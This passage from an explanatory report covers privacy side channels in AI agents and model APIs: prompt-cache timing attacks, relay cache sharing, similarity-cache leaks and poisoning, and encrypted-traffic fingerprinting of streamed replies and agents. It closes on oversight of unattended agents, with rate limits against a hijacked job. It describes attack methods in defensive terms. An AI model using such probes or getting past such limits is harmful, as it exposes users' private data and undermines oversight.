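| Use a local substitute for the outside service | 42% |

A list of permitted tools also left the rate at 97%. The tasks made the leak unusually easy to detect, because the agent's real plan was fixed and there were only 30 possible topics. With 150 tasks and topics, the model identified about 10% when the harness sent every guess and 3% when it replaced sensitive wording, compared with less than 1% for random guessing. A control based on FIDES, the system that labels data by who may read it, did no better than sending everything, because it let sensitive topics reach approved services.

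Protecting these requests can add little delay. In a test with at least three parallel guesses, speculation reduced the median time by 12.3%, and replacing sensitive wording kept nearly all of that reduction. Deciding what counts as sensitive is harder. The prototype's automatic labels for request content scored only 0.10 out of 1 against a stronger model's labels.

The grinder firm could avoid most of this problem with a simpler rule. Its agent could fetch the sender's record from the firm's own database early, but wait for the main model's decision before searching the web for courier delays.

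### Timing leaks from shared prompt caches

If customers share a prompt cache, one can send a text and infer from a fast response that another customer recently sent it.

In September and October 2024, Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 providers for shared prompt caches (*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, 2025). One account sent a random prompt of 5,000 tokens, and another then sent a prompt with the same first 95%. If the second account's responses tended to arrive sooner than responses to entirely new prompts, the two accounts shared a cache.

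Gu and colleagues detected caching at eight providers and cache sharing among all customers at seven. After they reported the problem, at least five providers made changes. The leak was limited because an attacker had to guess the text before testing it. The researchers couldn't recover unknown prompts in practice, partly because each test put their own text into the cache.

#### Relays can undo a provider's fix

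Many companies reach models through a relay, a service that forwards requests from many customers, often through its own account with the provider. In tests from late 2025, *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) found that OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks kept customers' caches separate when they connected directly. Customers who connected through OpenRouter, a large relay, with its default settings shared caches at all three providers, although only 4.8% of the OpenAI tests showed sharing. OpenRouter customers who supplied their own provider keys had separate caches.

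Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) found in *KeyPooling* that one OpenRouter account could still detect text from another on 12 of the 28 model listings they tested. They didn't need to time responses, because providers report how many input tokens came from the cache. On one route, under favourable conditions, they used 258 requests to recover eight consecutive words they had planted, choosing each from four candidates. They found no stable way to extract arbitrary text.

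Agents may be easier to probe than chatbots because their prompts often begin with long public instructions that an outsider can copy. Sun and colleagues collected 17 such openings from coding agents, and all were long enough to qualify for caching under common rules.

The public part also makes a cheap solution possible. A relay can let customers share the cache for those instructions, then separate their caches before the first private word. Sun and colleagues estimate that this would raise costs by 1.7–2.5%, while fully separate caches would cost 2.3 to 3.1 times as much as sharing everything. The relay has to keep customers separate on every route, including backup routes, and the provider has to enforce the separation.

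#### Hiding the faster response

A provider could instead keep one shared cache and delay fast responses so that they look like slow ones. Customers would lose the speed, but the provider would still save computing power. *Mirage* (2026) describes a system that delays only traffic resembling an attack, so ordinary customers keep the faster responses.

*Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) shows that delaying a response isn't enough to hide whether the request's text was in the cache. When a server skips work for one request, it can start the requests behind it sooner, so an attacker can learn from those requests what was cached. In tests with real traffic patterns at up to half of one server's capacity, a single probe showed almost perfectly whether a text of at least 256 tokens was in the cache. Random delays had to be at least about ten times as long as the time saved to hide most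 of the signal.

They also prove that any speedup customers get from one another's cached text must reveal something about that text. If nothing may leak, only the provider can benefit from sharing. They recommend separate caches for groups that don't trust each other, so that each group still gains speed from its own earlier requests.

The grinder firm's email customers can't measure the model's response time precisely, so this timing leak is of little use to them. It matters more if the firm shares a relay with its competitors, because a competitor could test whether a leaked copy of the firm's instructions is genuine.

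### Wrong answers from similarity caches

A similarity cache works like the lookup of prebuilt actions, but it returns a stored answer instead of running stored tool calls. Gu and colleagues expect these caches to leak information through timing too, and a wrong match can also reveal private data directly.

Suppose the grinder firm adds a similarity cache to its website chat. Anna asks, "Where is my order?", and the agent replies with her delivery date and new address. When Ben asks the same question, the cache may send him Anna's reply. A stricter similarity threshold wouldn't prevent this, because the two questions are identical. Nor would the permission checks on the order lookup, because a cached reply skips the lookup.

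An attacker could also try to get a harmful answer into the cache, such as one with a link to a fake refund page. Until someone deleted the entry, the firm could send that answer to every customer who asked a similar question, whereas an ordinary injection affects one conversation.

The firm could keep a separate cache for each customer, though few customers ask the same thing twice. It would probably do better to cache only answers drawn from its public documents, such as how to clean a grinder or how long the warranty lasts. It should delete those answers whenever the documents change.

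### What streamed replies reveal

Streaming sends a reply in small pieces as the model generates it, so the user can start reading sooner. Encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of the pieces. An internet provider, or someone on the same Wi-Fi network, can record both.

McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether these patterns reveal a conversation's topic. They asked 28 models about the legality of money laundering in 100 different wordings, repeated each wording 100 times, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers on the encrypted traffic. For 13 models, the best classifier scored at least 98% on a measure that combines how many of the conversations about money laundering it finds with how often its flags are correct.

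The study also projected that, for 17 models, an observer could find at least a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 were about the topic. The data can't establish this, because even with no false alarms among all 11,716 unrelated questions, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as one in 3,900. At that rate, an observer who finds a fifth of the target conversations would average about 2.6 false alarms and 0.2 correct flags per 10,000 conversations. The patterns clearly contain information about the topic, but the study is weaker evidence that mass surveillance would be accurate.

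#### Providers' fixes

OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined or did not respond. OpenAI and Microsoft disguise the length of each piece of a reply by adding a random amount of text to it. On Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini, this lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post on the same research, describes the remaining risk as no longer practical. A drop of 4.6 points is weak evidence for this, though it may be true for rare topics, because the score overstates how easily they can be picked out.

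Sending several tokens at a time adds very little delay. At 100 tokens per second, groups of five delay the first word by 40 milliseconds. Grouping tokens removed most of the risk for most models McDonald and Bar Or tested, though GPT-4o mini's score fell only to 94.8%. Adding fake packets avoids the delay but typically doubles or triples the traffic.

Users can also turn streaming off. In a chat, a 300-token reply would then appear after 4 seconds instead of starting to appear after 1. This delay doesn't matter for the grinder firm's email agent, because nobody reads its replies as it writes them.

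#### Patterns from faster generation and from agents

Speculative decoding, in which the server guesses several tokens at once and the model checks them, creates another pattern that an observer can use. Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* quotes a study in which an observer could identify which of 50 prompts a user had sent. Accuracy was above 75% for all four methods tested. When the output was more random, accuracy ranged from 24% to 99.6%, compared with 2% for random guessing.

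Agents may reveal more than chatbots through their encrypted traffic because each task has its own sequence of model calls and pauses. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) reports that agents' tool use leaves recognisable patterns in this traffic. Turning off streaming doesn't remove the pauses between steps.

*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, September 2026) reports that a classifier could identify which of ten kinds of task a team of agents was doing from encrypted traffic alone, with up to 90.7% accuracy. The classifier could still identify tasks from the traffic of a single agent in the team. For ordinary chats, it chose the right one of six prompt categories 76.7% of the time.

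The observer in these tests knew all the possible categories in advance and had labelled examples of each, which made the job easier than it would be in real surveillance. The researchers also ran openly available models on their own server, so the results don't show how well the commercial providers' fixes work.

### More time for checks, but nobody watching

An agent that works in the background can use protections that would be too slow for a chat. A 30-second check on each of 500 steps takes just over four hours in total, which fits into a night. It also has little need for speculative calls or streamed output, so the firm can turn both off.

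When an agent runs in the background, nobody is there to notice if it starts doing something odd and stop it early. Anthropic warns that watching becomes less effective anyway as agents write more complex commands and people run several agents at once, so leaving an agent unwatched gives up less oversight than it seems to.

The harness can replace part of that protection with fixed limits. An agent that looks up one customer record every ten seconds could read 3,600 records in a ten-hour night. If the grinder firm's overnight mail normally needs about 100 lookups, a limit of 150 would stop a hijacked job running at that pace after 25 minutes.
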